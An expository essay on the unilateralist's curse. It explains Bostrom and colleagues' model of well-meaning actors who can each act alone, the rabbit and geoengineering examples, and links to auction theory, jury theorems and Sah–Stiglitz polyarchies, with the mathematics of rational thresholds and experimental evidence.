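# The unilateralist's curse and the legitimacy of small groups acting for humanity

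## When one actor can decide for everyone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group of well-meaning people to do risky things too often when any one of them can act for all. It arises when they disagree about whether something that would affect everybody is a good idea, and nobody can stop a person who thinks it is. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the argument its standard form and uses the arrival of rabbits in Australia as one illustration.

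In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in the colony of Victoria, asked his family in England to send him some rabbits to hunt. Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day and went on to his estate, Barwon Park. Austin reportedly remarked that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Within three years a newspaper put their number in the thousands. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rabbits advanced by about 100 kilometres a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and that after fifty years they occupied an area thirteen times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. They still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

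People introduced rabbits to Australia for seventy years before Austin did, with little effect, although Bostrom and his co-authors present this as a case where many people could have introduced wild rabbits and one man did. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected more than 90 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits before Austin. Most releases on the mainland failed, which Peacock and Abbott attribute to quolls, a group of native marsupial predators. Alves and colleagues instead point to the rabbits' ancestry. They compared the DNA of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and found that 57 belonged to a single genetic group, which they traced to Austin's shipment. The earlier imports had mostly been tame domestic animals, whereas some of Austin's were wild-caught, and the wild ancestry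 probably helped their descendants survive. Many people had therefore acted before Austin, but one landowner's shipment was enough to start the lasting spread.

### The argument and its conditions

Stuart Armstrong used the name "unilateralist's curse" in the title of a 2012 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper for the same institute, set out the full argument and proposed a remedy, the principle of conformity, under which people in this position would act alone less often. *Social Epistemology* published a revised version in January 2016, which added real cases, including vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, and dropped a section on the worry that the remedy might strengthen groups that are already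 powerful.

An *initiative* is an action that one actor can take and that significantly affects many others. A *unilateralist situation* is one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others want. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for initiatives to go ahead too often in such situations when each actor follows only their own estimate of the common good.

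The problem also occurs in reverse, when any one actor can spoil an initiative. Some treaties take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. In these spoiler cases, the most pessimistic member decides the outcome, so good initiatives fail too often.

A hypothetical case from Bostrom and colleagues fits the definitions better than the rabbit case does. Twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the average global temperature by almost a degree. This can happen even if no nation is reckless. Suppose the spraying would do more harm than good, and each nation, judging independently, has a one in twenty chance of wrongly deciding to spray.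 The chance that at least one of them sprays is then about 64 per cent.

The argument applies where four conditions hold:

1. The actors share a goal. Each wants the initiative to happen only if it would serve the common good, which Bostrom and colleagues define loosely enough for people with different moral views to accept: it includes everyone's wellbeing, possibly how that wellbeing is distributed, and possibly other things of value. A factory owner who pollutes a river for profit also harms others by acting alone, but for a more familiar reason.
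2. Each actor can go ahead without the others' help or consent.
3. The actors judge separately, and any of them can be mistaken. They need not lean towards optimism. The errors can fall evenly on both sides of the truth and the curse still appears. What matters is that the errors are to some degree independent. Twenty nations that all rely on the same faulty climate model will go wrong together or not at all, much as a single nation would.
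4. The initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. Sulfate particles cool the planet equally well from anyone's aircraft. Where one actor would do the thing more safely than another, the group has a further question to settle, namely who should do it.

Irreversibility makes the curse worse because nobody can correct the error afterwards, but a milder form of the problem remains when others can undo the action. They waste effort undoing it or get into a tug-of-war with whoever keeps repeating it.

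The rabbits fit these conditions rather poorly. Austin and Thomas Holt, another landowner who imported rabbits, both wanted sport, according to *Australia's Rabbits* (McLennan, 2015). The effects depended heavily on whose rabbits they were. There is also little sign that other settlers had weighed the danger and held back; wild rabbits were hard to get and awkward to ship. The episode does show how much damage one person's misjudgment can do when he needs nobody's agreement, but it is weak evidence that groups of careful, public-spirited people run into the same problem, so the argument has to rely on its logic for that claim.

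### Auctions and juries

Much of that logic comes from the study of auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill under the same stretch of seabed. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company asks its own geologists for an estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the company with the highest estimate will usually win the auction and then find less oil than it expected. Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield described this problem in 1971, and economists call it the winner's curse. Thaler and Imas (2025) explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the engineers recognized that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the auctions it enters. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports an experiment in which business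 students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was still $10.01. A bidder who understands the problem bids below their own best estimate. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the economist Robert Wilson worked out the best strategy for doing so.

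Bostrom and colleagues extend the same structure from buying to acting. The nation that sprays the particles corresponds to the company that wins the lease, because each made the most favourable estimate in its group. Bostrom and colleagues note one difference, which is that a bidder wants a good deal for itself, while the actor in a unilateralist situation is trying to do what is best for everyone. The unilateralist case is also worse because the harm reaches others. A company that overpays loses its own money, but when a nation misjudges the climate, the other nineteen suffer the consequences too, although they judged correctly.

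This may seem to conflict with the familiar idea that groups judge better than individuals. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic statement of that idea, a theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and one among 101 people about 98 per cent.

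Now take the same people, put a harmful initiative in front of them, and let any one of them carry it out. Three people avoid the mistake only if all three judge correctly, which happens about 22 per cent of the time. With 101 people it practically never happens. Their judgment is exactly as good as before, but extra people now make the outcome worse, because the rule for turning opinions into action has changed. (If the initiative is a good one the rule works nicely: the chance that at least one of three people sees its merit and acts is about 94 per cent.)

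Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to settle near the truth, while the highest estimate tends to move further above it. In a unilateralist situation, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues describe the theorem in terms of estimates, whereas Condorcet dealt with votes, but the contrast they draw is sound.

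The comparison also inherits some of the theorem's problems. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argued that no single understanding of probability supports both of Condorcet's assumptions, that voters are competent and that they judge independently. In a later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keep the more modest one that larger groups are more reliable. Independence matters to the curse too, so a similarly modest conclusion seems right. Experts in one field read the same journals and learn from the same teachers, so their mistakes overlap, and twenty of them may pose only as much risk as a much smaller number of independent judges. The risk still grows as more people gain the power to act, but more slowly than it would if their judgments were independent.

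### A wrong decision and an unauthorized one

People may object to someone acting alone on everyone's behalf because the decision is likely to be wrong, or because nobody gave that person the right to make it. They often raise both objections at once and easily confuse them, but either can be valid without the other.

Australia's rabbits can illustrate both. Suppose the parliament of Victoria had debated Austin's plan in 1859. It might have consulted naturalists, noted that seventy years of earlier imports had done no great harm, and voted to let him go ahead. The rabbits would still have overrun the country, but the voters of Victoria could hardly have complained that he acted without permission. People in New South Wales, which the rabbits had reached by 1880, might have felt differently.

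In an attempt to get rid of rabbits, Australian government scientists held trials of the viral disease myxomatosis on the Murray River in 1950, and it spread with astonishing speed, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*. Suppose a farmer had obtained the virus a year earlier and released it on his own initiative, with the same results. If the scientists' decision to release it was good, his presumably was too. But thousands of Australians had made a living during the Depression by selling rabbit meat and skins, and anyone still in that trade could fairly have asked who had put this farmer in charge.

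"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016) addresses the complaint about wrong decisions. Its test for a policy is whether initiatives would still go ahead too often, or too seldom, if everyone followed it. A policy can pass that test without giving anybody a right to decide. One rule that passes, offered as a toy example, lets the tallest person capable of the initiative decide alone. This removes the curse because height is unrelated to optimism, so the choice no longer falls automatically to whoever has the most optimistic estimate. The paper gives two objections to the rule, that the tallest person might have poor judgment and that people would be unlikely to accept it. It does not include the objection that being tall gives nobody authority over anyone else, which for many people would be the first.

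The two complaints partly overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or affect others, comes only from how a decision is made or partly from its content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. On the second view, a group that keeps deciding badly may weaken its own claim to decide. Bostrom and colleagues come closest to the question of rights when they discuss who should vote on an initiative. They imagine three actors who could undertake it, two of them in favour, and millions of other people who would be affected, nearly all of whom think it harmful. They write that it might seem morally better to count everyone affected, but they also see reasons for excluding some people, and they leave the question to others.

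## Why the most optimistic actor ends up deciding

Bostrom and colleagues put the argument into a small mathematical model, which lets readers work out how large the effect is and which assumptions it depends on.

An initiative has a true value to the world, V*, which is positive if the initiative would make the world better off and negative if it would make it worse off. N actors consider the initiative, and none of them knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error. The errors are random and independent, and F(x) is the probability that any given error is x or lower. A *naive actor* proceeds whenever their estimate is above zero.

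Suppose V* is −1, so the initiative is harmful. A naive actor wrongly proceeds only if their error is greater than +1, since anything smaller leaves the estimate at or below zero. For harmful initiatives in general, the error has to exceed −V*, which happens with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*)

Nothing happens only if every actor avoids this mistake. One actor avoids it with probability F(−V*) and, because the errors are independent, all N avoid it with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them proceeds is therefore

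P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For their figures, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero and with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of errors then lie between −1 and +1, so V* = −1 is a harm about as large as a typical error. A single naive actor undertakes such an initiative about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors the chance that somebody does is 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. (The paper has the chance passing 50 per cent at four actors. The exact figure is 49.9, so it takes a fifth.) The same formula gives the chance for other group sizes and other degrees of harm:

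| Naive actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

Each actor recognizes that an action with a value of −2 is harmful about 98 times in 100, yet in a group of twenty, at least one member will undertake it more than a third of the time. For a given group size, these odds depend only on the size of the harm relative to the actors' errors, so doubling everyone's errors has the same effect as halving the harm.

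### How unbiased people make a biased group

Although none of these actors leans towards action, the group does, because it corrects only one kind of mistake. If one actor underrates a good initiative, another can still undertake it, but the others' better judgment doesn't stop an actor who overrates a bad one. Five actors miss an initiative worth +1 only if all five estimates fall below zero, which happens about once in 10,000 times. In 58 per cent of cases, at least one of the five undertakes an initiative worth −1.

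In the model, the highest estimate tends to overshoot the true value by more in larger groups. The highest error averages +1.16 in a group of five and +1.87 in a group of twenty. If five actors assess an initiative worth −1, their highest estimate will on average be slightly above zero.

A group that acts too often is not always worse off than a lone actor, because its extra members also undertake good initiatives that the lone actor would have missed. Suppose that good initiatives worth +1 and bad ones worth −1 are equally common. A single naive actor then gains 0.34 per initiative on average. Two naive actors gain exactly the same, because the extra good initiatives they undertake offset the extra bad ones. With five actors the average gain falls to 0.21, and with twenty it is close to zero. If bad initiatives are more common than good ones, adding even a second actor does net harm.

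As N grows, the chance that somebody proceeds climbs towards certainty for almost any distribution of errors, not just a bell curve. The exception, which Bostrom and colleagues give in a note to their 2013 working paper, is when errors have an upper limit. If nobody ever overestimates an initiative's value by more than 1, an initiative worth −2 will never happen, however many people could undertake it. Some ideas may be so plainly terrible that no well-meaning person would try them.

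The tendency also does not depend on the errors being centred on zero. A general bias towards optimism makes mistaken action more likely, but it would mislead a lone actor too, so it is a separate problem. A bias towards pessimism can partly cancel the curse. If every actor's estimate is half a unit too low, the chance that at least one of five actors undertakes an initiative worth −1 drops from 58 to 29 per cent, but with eleven actors it is back above half.

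All this concerns naive actors, who don't consider why nobody else has gone ahead. Someone who did would want a higher estimate before acting, and the post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* rightly stresses that the central result depends on actors being naive in this way.

### When any one actor can block

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the spoiler case with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

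The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Treat blocking as the action. Its value is −V*, so blocking a good initiative is now the harmful thing to do. A naive actor blocks when their estimate of V* falls below zero, which happens with probability F(−V*), and the probability that at least one of N actors blocks is

1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

If each of five actors has a veto and their errors are normally distributed, the chance that at least one of them blocks a good initiative worth +1 is again 58 per cent. A bad initiative worth −1 gets through only if all five mistake it for a good one, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Giving every member a veto therefore stops more bad initiatives but also blocks more good ones. Whether the group gains depends on how common bad initiatives are and how much harm they do.

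### Shared errors

Actors who rely on the same information make overlapping mistakes, which weakens the curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that allowing for this would make the model far more complex, but the effect is fairly easy to see in a simple version.

Correlation between the actors' errors weakens the curse, but only perfect correlation removes it. If half of the variation in each actor's error comes from a source they all share, the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5. The chance that at least one of five actors proceeds with an initiative worth −1 then falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, roughly the risk from three independent actors. For twenty actors it falls from 97 to about 65 per cent, roughly the risk from six. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all the actors make the same decision, and the chance is 16 per cent whatever the size of the group.

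N should therefore be the number of separate judgments, which can be far smaller than the number of people. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post critical of the argument, imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. In the model, those people count as one judge, though any of them can act. Their shared opinion lowers the chance of a stray mistake, but if the guru is wrong, a vote among the followers would not help.

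### Unequal judges

The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organizations that work to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems whose mental states might matter morally. AI companies announce a new design that makes such minds more likely, and each organization has to decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue now. Waiting would probably lead to better policies, but they might come too late. In hard cases like this, each organization judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If waiting is in fact better, the chance that all ten see this is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is about 65 per cent.

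Suppose instead that nine of the organizations are right 99 per cent of the time and the tenth only 60 per cent. The chance of a mistake is then 45 per cent, whereas without the tenth organization it would be under 9 per cent. For a given average error rate, a group whose members differ in reliability is always riskier than one whose members are equally reliable, because the others cannot correct the least reliable member's mistakes.

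The essay makes a good case that differences in reliability also undermine the assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. An organization that misjudges whether to start a campaign is probably also more likely to run it badly. Unilateral action will also tend to come from those most willing to take risks, and from those who thought of the idea and are fond of it. Each of these makes the curse worse than the simple model implies. The opposite can happen if the boldest actor is bold because they know something the others do not, but then their estimate is better than the others', so they hardly count as a weak judge.

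### Actors who want different things

Everyone in the model has the same goal. Take that away, and part of the result goes with it.

In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) studied groups whose members have different preferences, with business firms in mind. They worked out what a firm would appear to want, judging only from the projects it accepts. If any one member can approve a project, the firm behaves roughly like whichever member likes that project most, so the most favourable actor still decides even when nobody has made an error. If approval must be unanimous, the firm behaves roughly like the member who likes the project least.

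When actors have different values, it no longer follows that the initiative happens too often, because they share no standard for "too often", as another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. An observer can supply one, such as the average of everyone's values. By that standard, each actor's estimate departs from V* both because they misjudge the facts and because they weigh them differently. If differences in values vary as much as errors of judgment do, and independently of them, the chance that at least one of five actors undertakes an initiative worth −1 rises from 58 to about 75 per cent. Sharing information would reduce the errors but not the differences in values. Someone who rejects the observer's standard, however, has no reason to see the result as a mistake.

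A self-interested actor can harm the common good by correctly judging that an initiative will benefit the actor, or by overestimating that benefit. Only the second case resembles the curse, and outsiders often cannot tell which has occurred. In 2011 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements, on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks. The veto fits the spoiler model if that was a sincere estimate of the common good. But it may also have reflected American interests, in which case the model is little help in judging whether the veto was a mistake.

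### Actions that others can undo or stop

The figures so far assume that a bad initiative does its full damage. If others can reverse a bad initiative after a tenth of its harm is done, five naive actors facing the same even mix of initiatives worth +1 and −1 gain an average of 0.47 per initiative, against 0.41 for one actor alone. The group still undertakes too many of the bad initiatives (58 per cent), but it benefits from having more people free to act. In this example, five actors do better than one as long as reversal prevents more than about 62 per cent of the harm.

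Reversal on that scale requires somebody to notice the damage in time. Bostrom and colleagues note that bad consequences may not be obvious until they have occurred. Some acts also cannot be undone, such as a newspaper naming a suspect whom the police have not yet charged.

Other people may be able to stop an initiative before it does any harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule but also flags possible side effects. Many others are searching too, so the researcher who puts a molecule forward may simply be the most optimistic. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly put it forward anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. In the model, if later checks stop nine bad initiatives in ten, the 58 per cent figure for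 five actors falls to about 6 per cent.

Armstrong accepts the argument and asks where it matters. The malaria researcher is not strictly in a unilateralist situation, because nobody can put a drug on the market alone. Armstrong argues that many apparent cases of the curse are like this, because societies have built institutions that make use of people's errors or contain them. For example, entrepreneurs mostly back ideas that others think worthless, and mostly fail, but their failures do little harm to everyone else, who can benefit a lot from the successes.

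He expects the curse to matter where such protection is missing. In the 1920s, governments were poorly equipped to catch and regulate pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol had nobody to correct his mistakes and should have taken far more care. New technologies often arrive before any regulation. The curse is also a problem for small risks of extreme harm, partly because there is little data about them. People then have to rely on different theoretical models, so their estimates vary more. Doubling the spread of errors in the five-actor example raises the chance of a mistake from 58 to 84 per cent.

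Armstrong is less convincing on climate engineering. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet against everyone else's wishes, since governments now settle such matters through long negotiations. He may be right about a city, but it is hard to name anyone who could stop a determined government of a large country the way a regulator can stop a drug by refusing to license it.

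### Initiatives that need several actors

The essay on digital minds also considers an initiative that no organization can carry out alone but any two can carry out together. If ten organizations are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two make the same mistake is 26 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for at least one.

Better checking could achieve about as much. The essay supposes that each organization looks for flaws in its own reasoning, then asks outsiders to look too, and that this cuts its error rate from 10 to 3 per cent. The chance that at least one of the ten errs then falls to 26 per cent as well. These error rates are invented, so they are not evidence of how well such checking works in practice.

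With either improvement, the risk still rises as the number of organizations grows. With twenty organizations instead of ten and the original error rate, the chance that at least two are wrong is 61 per cent. If all of them check carefully and any one can act, the risk is back to 65 per cent once there are 35 organizations.

Economists worked out most of this long before anyone wrote about a unilateralist's curse. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compared two ways of organizing decisions about projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. A project that one unit turns down can go to the next, much as an inventor refused by one bank can try another. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. The polyarchy accepts more good projects than the hierarchy, but also more bad ones. Polyarchy corresponds to the case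 where anyone can act, and hierarchy to the case where anyone can block.

Some empirical evidence supports this pattern. In 2012 Felipe Csaszar examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds and classified the funds by how their managers made decisions. The decentralized funds accepted more investments, missed fewer good ones and made more bad ones. Fund managers are trying to make money for their investors, so the study doesn't test how altruists behave, but it does suggest that the approval rule has roughly the predicted effect on professional decisions.

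In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz gave the general formula. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, and the project needs at least k approvals, the probability that it goes ahead is

h = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting k to 1 gives the polyarchy, and setting k to n gives the hierarchy. Like Bostrom and colleagues, Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members want the same thing and differ only in their judgments. They also assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, without their reasons.

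They asked how many approvals a group should require, and the answer depends on the projects. The worse the typical project is, the more approvals the group should require. A larger group should also require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the group. If people hardly ever approve a bad project but often reject good ones, one approval can be enough. When the average project is worth doing and two judges are equally reliable, letting either one approve a project is better than requiring both. A later note by other researchers, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually not the best arrangement.

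The curse therefore looks like an ordinary result of choosing k badly. For the ten organizations, k = 1 is a very poor choice, because requiring a second approval would stop about 39 of every 100 bad initiatives and block a good one less than once in 100 million times. This benefit depends on the second organization judging independently. If each organization has a partner that approves whatever it proposes, any one of them can in effect still act alone, and the chance of a mistake returns to 65 per cent.

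## What rational actors would do, and what people do

Someone who wonders why nobody else has gone ahead can work out, without consulting anyone, how much more careful to be than a naive actor.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of scientists who, while working on an HIV vaccine, accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences or help somebody build a weapon. Suppose one of the scientists studies the matter and leans towards publishing. Her choice matters only if all the others stay silent, because if a colleague publishes anyway, her own decision changes nothing. But if colleagues as competent as she is have studied the same question and would all stay silent, they probably think less of the idea than she does, and she may well have missed something. She should therefore judge publication on the assumption that everyone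 else has decided against it.

She doesn't need to know what the others have decided, because she is only working out what would be true in the one case where her choice changes the outcome. The reasoning also holds if she publishes first. If a colleague would have published next month anyway, publishing today only makes the result public sooner.

A careful bidder does the same thing when valuing an oil lease on the assumption that their own bid will win. Economists call lowering a bid for this reason "bid shading". Armstrong also makes the comparison with auctions, and applies it to large technology companies, which can release a new product to a vast number of people at once. He thinks such a company may still go ahead, but shouldn't rely on its own first judgment of the product.

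Spoiler cases reverse the assumption. A country with a veto should judge a resolution as if every other member supports it, and block it only if it still has doubts.

### How high the threshold should be

Bostrom and colleagues quantify this caution for actors who cannot communicate but who all follow the same rule, which is to act only if their estimate is above a threshold, T. The actors also need some idea of what initiatives are usually worth. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that V* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. As before, each actor's estimate is V* plus an error, which also has a standard deviation of 1.

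A lone actor can use a threshold of zero, acting whenever their estimate of V* is positive. Half the variation in that estimate is noise, so their best guess at V* is half the estimate, which has the same sign.

Now add another actor. If the two could compare their estimates, x₁ and x₂, their best guess at V* would be (x₁ + x₂)/3. They can't, so take an actor whose own estimate is exactly T. This actor's choice matters only if the other's estimate is below T. At the right threshold, acting in that situation should on average neither gain nor lose anything:

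E[V* | x₁ = T, x₂ < T] = 0

Since the best guess is a third of the sum of the two estimates, this is the same as

E[x₂ | x₁ = T, x₂ < T] = −T

The positive threshold T is right when the other actor's estimate averages −T in the cases where that estimate falls below T.

The rest is a calculation with bell curves. Someone who knows only that x₁ = T expects x₂ to be around T/2, with a variance of 3/2. Of that variance, 1/2 comes from the remaining uncertainty about V* and 1 from the other actor's error. The average of the part of this curve that lies below T is

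T/2 − √(3/2) × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = T/√6

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. Setting this average equal to −T and rearranging gives

T = √(2/3) × φ(z)/Φ(z)

T appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by trial and error. At T = 0.54, z is 0.22 and the right-hand side also comes to 0.54. An actor who knew only their own estimate of 0.54 would expect the initiative to be worth 0.27. Learning that the other actor's estimate is lower reduces that expected value to zero.

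For four actors the threshold is about 1, and for five it is about 1.13. In terms of confidence, an actor with one counterpart should be about 65 per cent sure, on their own evidence, that the initiative is good. The figure rises to 76 per cent with three counterparts and 79 per cent with four.

This modest increase in caution removes most of the problem. If all five actors use the threshold, the chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 58 to about 8 per cent. But the chance that none of them undertakes an initiative worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 5 per cent.

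The right threshold also depends on what the other actors would do. If an actor knows that their only counterpart is naive and would act on any estimate above zero, the counterpart's inaction is stronger evidence against the initiative, and the threshold rises to about 0.84. If the counterpart would never act regardless of the evidence, their inaction is no evidence and the threshold falls to zero. If there is only an even chance that each actor has considered the initiative, the threshold is about 0.21.

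Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can use this method much in practice. It requires some idea of how many others could act, and people can rarely put a number on the value of a real initiative, which they would need in order to compare and adjust it. People also have limited ability to calculate, and they are biased.

They are similarly cautious about a theorem of the mathematician Robert Aumann, which seems to offer a way out of the curse when actors can communicate. Aumann showed that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot keep disagreeing. If every actor reached the same estimate, the curse would disappear. But people seldom start from the same assumptions, and the obstacles to sharing information also make it hard to share honest estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that different starting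 assumptions do not fully justify naive action, especially when the evidence is accurate. That seems right, because colleagues' silence can be a warning even if they don't share all of someone's assumptions.

### When the evidence is only a yes or a no

The post reaches a less comfortable result by giving each actor a simpler kind of evidence. It applies Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 work on juries. When a conviction requires a unanimous jury, one vote to acquit decides the case, just as one scientist can make the discovery public.

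Suppose there are n scientists, and publication is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with probability p. They all want the right outcome and consider publishing by mistake and staying silent by mistake equally bad.

Suppose also that each of them simply follows their signal. A scientist with a favourable signal then asks what would be true if her choice were decisive. All n − 1 colleagues would have to be silent, which means that all of them received unfavourable signals. Her signal cancels out one of theirs, and n − 2 unfavourable signals remain. The probability that publication is good is therefore

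1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

With three scientists and signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, this comes to 25 per cent. With fifteen scientists, it is less than one in a million. She should therefore stay silent despite her favourable signal, and so should any colleague in her position. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, so it is not an equilibrium for every scientist to follow their signal.

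It would not be rational for everyone to stay silent whatever their signal. If they did, a member of the group could infer nothing from her colleagues' silence about what they had learned. Her own signal would be her only evidence, and since it is right 75 per cent of the time, she should publish if it favours publishing.

If all the scientists are to follow the same strategy, the way out of this circle is to randomize. A scientist with an unfavourable signal stays silent, and one with a favourable signal publishes with probability r. The higher r is, the more her colleagues' silence counts against publication. At the right value, their silence exactly offsets her own signal, leaving her at 50 per cent and indifferent between the two choices:

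p/(1 − p) × [(1 − rp) / (1 − r(1 − p))]^(n − 1) = 1

The top of the fraction in square brackets is the chance that a colleague stays silent when publication is good, and the bottom is the same chance when publication is harmful. For fifteen scientists and 75 per cent accuracy, r is about 0.15, so each scientist with a favourable signal publishes about 15 per cent of the time.

A group of rational scientists still makes many mistakes. Fifteen of them would publish a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for fifteen naive scientists, and would withhold a good paper about 18 per cent of the time. Adding more rational scientists hardly helps. As their number grows, the chance of publishing a harmful paper approaches 1 − (1/3)^(1/2), or about 42 per cent, and the chance of withholding a good one approaches (1/3)^(3/2), or about 19 per cent. If the fifteen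 decided by majority vote instead, they would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, and the error rate would shrink towards zero in larger groups.

The fifteen scientists would even do better to let one of them decide alone. A single scientist following a signal is wrong 25 per cent of the time, while the fifteen who randomize are wrong about 30 per cent of the time on average. Having one person decide while the rest stay out is also an equilibrium, but the group needs a way to choose that person.

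The post suggests that Bostrom and colleagues may therefore have been too optimistic in saying that rationality lifts the curse. The two results differ because the actors can receive different kinds of evidence. In the yes-or-no version, every signal is equally weak, so nobody ever learns enough to justify overruling fourteen silent colleagues. In the bell-curve version, an actor will occasionally see evidence so favourable that it outweighs the others' silence, and if everyone raises their threshold appropriately, mistakes become rarer as the group grows. For rare catastrophes, where there is little data, the yes-or-no version is probably closer to reality.

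How often a group makes each mistake also depends on how bad each one is. If wrongly publishing is twice as bad as wrongly withholding, a large group of rational scientists publishes a harmful paper about 18 per cent of the time and withholds a good one about 54 per cent of the time.

### How well people draw the inference

Most people seem to need a lot of practice before they reason like this. A standard laboratory test is the takeover game, in which a buyer makes a single offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. Suppose its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer offers 60. The seller accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to them, so an accepted offer buys a company worth, on average, 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer, for an average loss of 15. Any other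 positive offer also loses money on average, so the buyer should offer nothing, but participants regularly bid far too much.

Cohen and Li (2026) review this and related experiments in *Cursed Rationalizability*. They describe people who make the mistake as "cursed" players, who understand how often others act but ignore the connection between those actions and what the others know. A cursed player in the HIV example might know that her colleagues usually stay silent, but she would not take their silence as a sign that publication is dangerous. Like a naive actor, she would publish whenever her own signal was favourable.

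Several recent experiments suggest that the mistake comes from difficulty with contingent thinking, which is working out what would follow if some event, such as winning an auction, had already happened. General optimism doesn't explain it, because Holt and Sherman (1994) could make buyers offer too little as well as too much by changing the range of possible values in the takeover game. The mistake doesn't seem to come from false beliefs about opponents either. Nagel and colleagues found evidence against that explanation in a 2025 experiment where participants bid against computer players that copied the participants' own earlier behaviour.

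Experience helps people avoid the winner's curse, but slowly and not always in new settings. According to Cohen and Li, the curse persists in laboratory auctions despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among people with a great deal of practice. Construction firm managers, who bid for contracts at work, did no better in the laboratory than students.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites some evidence that people do act rationally. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms' bidding in US federal auctions was impressively rational. In jury experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), individuals adjusted their votes to the unanimity rule roughly as the theory predicts, although the theory predicted the verdicts less well.

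Practice and feedback may explain why the findings differ. A firm that bids for many leases eventually finds out what each one was worth, and can learn to bid less. A scientist who has accidentally made a dangerous virus will probably have to decide whether to publish such a result only once in her life, and if she stays silent she may never learn whether she was right. The auction firms are therefore a poor guide to how she would behave.

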